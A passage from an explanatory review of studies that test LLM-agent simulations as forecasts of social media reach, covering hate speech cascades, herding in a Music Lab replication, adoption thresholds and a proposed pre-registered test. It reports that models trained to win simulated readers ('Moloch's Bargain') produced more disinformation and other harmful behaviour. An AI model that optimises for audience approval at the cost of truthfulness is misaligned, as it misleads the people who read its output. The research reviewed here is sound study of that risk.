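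*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) compared simulations with the real spread of three hateful posts and one harmless entertainment post on Bluesky, each with more than 2,000 reposts. In the simulations, posts could spread only through the follow links among the people who had reposted them. Even if every agent had reshared everything it received, the hateful posts would have reached only 8% to 24% of their real reposters, and the entertainment post 87%. Most people who reposted the hateful posts followed nobody who had reposted them earlier, and Huang suggests they saw the posts through Bluesky's algorithmic feeds. A simulation without those feeds will underestimate the reach of such posts, however realistic its agents are.

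Huang therefore compared only the shape of the cascades and the kinds of people in them. Only agents with individual profiles treated hateful and harmless posts differently, but a single language model without profiles more closely matched the actual share of hostile reposters and the cascades' structure. Detailed identities did not reliably help in headline tests either. Maiorano's panel of ten personas did worse than a generic reader on Upworthy headlines, though it did better in a less controlled comparison of Reddit titles.

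The wording of the instructions also changed Huang's results. When he asked models to play a user and decide whether to reshare, their safety training led them to refuse to reshare hateful posts, and in a pilot the harmless post spread far more than the hateful ones. He then asked instead for the probability that such a user would reshare. A developer who overlooked this problem could mistake the models' refusals for evidence that propaganda would not spread.

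*Ahead of the Spread* (2026) applies a similar approach to news stories and reports that its simulated cascades resemble real ones in depth, density and average number of connections. A simulation can match these averages and still fail to predict which story will spread.

### The Music Lab with language models

The Music Lab is a human benchmark for how agents respond to each other's choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated its design with 13 language models. Five, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other eight, including GPT-4o and Google's small Gemma 3 models, answer directly.

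The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that they could not be in any model's training data, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

Each model had 17 separate worlds. In the one independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order without counts. Eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each displayed the counts but kept the order random, and eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size also sorted the titles by count. The study used 168,480 agents in total.

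Hashemi and colleagues measured how far popularity moved away from the agents' independent judgement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D = sum over all songs of p × log(p ÷ q)*

Here *p* is a song's share of recommendations in an influence world and *q* is its share in the independent world. *D* is 0 if the shares are the same in both worlds, and it would be 0.37 if two songs were equally popular in the independent world but split 90 to 10 under influence. Under strong influence, *D* averaged 1.62 for the non-reasoning models and about 0.5 for the reasoning models. The average over all 13 models was about four times the human value under strong influence and nine times under weak influence.

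Parallel worlds of agents also diverged more from each other, on average, than those of human listeners. Under strong influence, unpredictability averaged 0.029 for the non-reasoning models, more than twice the human figure, and about 0.015 for the reasoning models, slightly above it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly below the human figure. In the independent worlds, where there was no influence, the agents' unpredictability was a little lower than that of the human listeners.

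The next table compares two predictors of a song's popularity: its share in the independent world, and its share among the first 30 agents or people in the same influence world. Each cell gives the correlation under weak influence, then under strong influence.

| Population | Independent appeal | First 30 choosers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the Music Lab | 0.74, then 0.56 | 0.32, then 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74, then 0.69 | 0.88, then 0.88 |
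| Non-reasoning models (average) | 0.49, then 0.34 | 0.87, then 0.93 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted those of the other 690 almost perfectly (0.998), while independent appeal predicted popularity very poorly (0.12). In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, downloads matched independent appeal better in the second half than in the first, whereas the average change among the language models under strong influence was close to zero.

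Differences in experimental design may explain some of the gap between people and models. People listened to songs, chose how many to try and downloaded them for themselves, while agents read lyrics, had to pick exactly four songs and recommended them to others. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, though unpredictability fell only from 0.024 to 0.020. Another difference probably makes the models look better than they should. People favoured titles near the top of the list even when the order was random, and most models did not, so part of the apparent human herding under strong influence comes from a habit of starting at the top.

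More capable models herded less. A model's score on a general capability index correlated at −0.85 with its divergence under strong influence. Models newer than these 13 may therefore behave more like humans, but a forecaster would have to test each one before relying on it.

### What excessive herding does to a forecast

If simulated users copy each other more than people do, early agents will have too much influence on the outcome. Repeated runs will then differ too much, and the forecast will attribute too much of a post's success to luck rather than to the post itself.

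The simulation may also let a weak post keep an accidental lead for far too long. In van de Rijt's example of self-correction, option A starts with 95% of the choices although only 15% of people would pick it on their own. Suppose each new person gives weight *w* to the crowd and 1 − *w* to their own preference. On average, the gap between A's overall share and 15% then shrinks in proportion to

*N^−(1 − w)*

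where *N* is the number of choices so far. If people weigh the two equally, the gap halves each time the number of choices grows fourfold. If agents give the crowd a weight of 0.9, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many choices. A simulation of ordinary length would show A winning permanently, when real people would soon have abandoned it.

Stronger herding can also inflate total reach. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) repeated two human experiments with five language models. In one, 277 people had chosen which energy policy, if any, to support after seeing each policy's features and the percentage of their peers who supported it. In the other, 284 people had chosen whether to switch to a new messaging app. The researchers gave each AI agent one participant's demographic profile and similar choices.

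Feng and colleagues used the answers to estimate adoption thresholds, the share of others who must adopt something before a given person does. All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. In the policy experiment, peer support accounted for 13% of the total importance people gave to the features, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 24% to 32% for models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The share for GPT-5 mini was 12%, but it still responded more strongly than people did to a given change in peer support.

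The researchers then simulated adoption on 18 real social networks. When GPT-3.5 agents replaced 20% of the people, 1.14 times as many members supported an energy policy and 2.22 times as many switched apps. Adoption rose further as the share of agents increased, so the error could be larger in a fully simulated audience. Feng and colleagues warn that forecasts made with current language models may overestimate how far something spreads. But their human thresholds come from hypothetical choices in a survey, so even a simulation that matched them perfectly might not match behaviour on a platform.

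A forecaster could try to correct for herding by adjusting the agents until their thresholds match those of humans. The size of the correction would probably differ by model and by subject, as it did between policies and apps.

### The rules of the simulated world

Even with perfect agents, a simulation needs a ranking algorithm, and outsiders have to guess how the real one works. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how much the rules can matter. Chupilkin had four buyers and four sellers trade under five sets of rules, using agents from four model families. The agents, their payoff instructions and the value of the goods to each of them stayed the same. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central system collected sealed bids and matched them, and 56.4% when the software paired them at random to bargain.

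That 32-point difference is larger than the 24-point difference between the best model, GPT-5, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 81% and 57% over the five sets of rules. The rules also changed which model did best. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% with central matching but 35% in an auction where traders arrived one at a time.

Human traders also do better under some rules than others, so the agents' sensitivity is not a flaw in itself. But it makes reach harder to forecast, because two researchers could use the same agents, make different reasonable guesses about a platform's ranking algorithm and get very different results. Liu and colleagues found that their simulation was less accurate when they replaced interest-based recommendations with popular or random posts. They could check this only because they already knew how far the event had spread.

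*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open models with published human results in five kinds of game, using 9,115 runs. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a shared pool. People typically contribute about half at first and much less by the tenth round. Eight of the eleven models with enough data started within 10 percentage points of the human level, but none ended within that margin, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple formula, in which players contribute if others do, reproduced the human decline, from 48% to 7%.

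This pattern is a reason for caution about forecasts of cascades, which depend on people responding to each other over many rounds. Agents could match people's first reactions to a post and still produce the wrong cascade.

Trivial details also changed some results. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the instructions listed two options, cooperation in one model fell by 58 percentage points. Such changes, which gave the agents no new information, had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content of the instructions, such as giving an agent a selfish personality. The models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones may be more stable.

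### Pleasing a simulated audience

Simulated users may also like different things from real ones. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked each by its votes relative to other answers to the same question. They also asked models from four families to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. To attract more votes, the models added evidence, explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Real answers with more votes tended to have stronger emotion, more striking language and slightly less explicit reasoning. A scoring rule learned from the model-written answers correlated with the votes on real answers at between −0.04 and −0.10, so it was no better than guessing.

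Training on behaviour can reduce this problem. A trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters judged headlines better than every large model that Jung and An prompted without training. But in predicting news clicks, an untrained model given a reader's history did as well as a trained one. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) also built its agents from records of real behaviour, and they correctly predicted the better version in 75% to 80% of comparisons from 40 past tests.

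Simulated audiences are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated ways to increase engagement with news. Its results matched those of an earlier study in direction but not in raw effect size.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over simulated readers. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated readers compared the texts in pairs. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts and, in one version, on the readers' comments as well. After training with comments, one model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the other's did so 52.4% of the time.

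After training, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Training made harmful behaviour more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour that El and Zou examined.

El and Zou also tested whether the gains carried over to people. Human judges preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that simulated feedback can make a sales pitch more appealing. But El and Zou did not test the social media posts on people, and their simulated readers never saw each other's choices, so the "engagement" they measured is a preference between two texts rather than reach.

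A developer should not use the same simulated audience both to train a model and to forecast its reach. Training rewards whatever the simulated readers like, including things that real readers don't care about, so their approval will tend to overstate the improvement.

### What a valid test would need

A convincing test would require forecasting the reach of real posts before they are published, when neither the researcher nor the language model can know the outcome. Jung and An fixed their main comparisons in advance, and Bin Tareaf publicly deposited the margins that would count as a match about three hours before his first run, but in both cases the human results already existed.

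The researcher would register the model version, instructions, simulated ranking algorithm and number of runs, along with a forecast for every post. Each forecast should give probabilities, such as a 5% chance of reaching 10,000 people. The test has to include every post the chosen accounts publish in a set period, because leaving out posts that failed to spread would repeat the problem with Community Notes data.

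The outcome should be the number of distinct people shown each post within a fixed time, such as a week. Many platforms report this number to the account's owner, so researchers could recruit owners who agree to share it.

The simulation should also have to beat a forecast based on the account's followers and past success, the best predictors on Twitter. Otherwise it could look impressive just by predicting large audiences for large accounts. A simple cascade model would be another useful comparison, since a formula outperformed the language models in Bin Tareaf's shared-pool game.

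Such a test can be small. If the account's record gives an R² of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale and adding the simulation raises it to 0.47, about 200 independent posts would be enough to detect the gain by the usual statistical standards. Posts from the same account are not independent, so the test would need more than that, but recruiting a few hundred accounts would still cost far less than buying enough advertising to compare 100 messages.

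The same data would reveal excessive herding, in which simulated agents copy one another more than people do. About 10% of posts given a 10% chance of passing some threshold should pass it. If nearly every outcome falls within the simulation's 90% ranges, those ranges are too wide, possibly because of herding. None of the studies described here has run a test that combined advance forecasts, real reach and a comparison with the account's past success.
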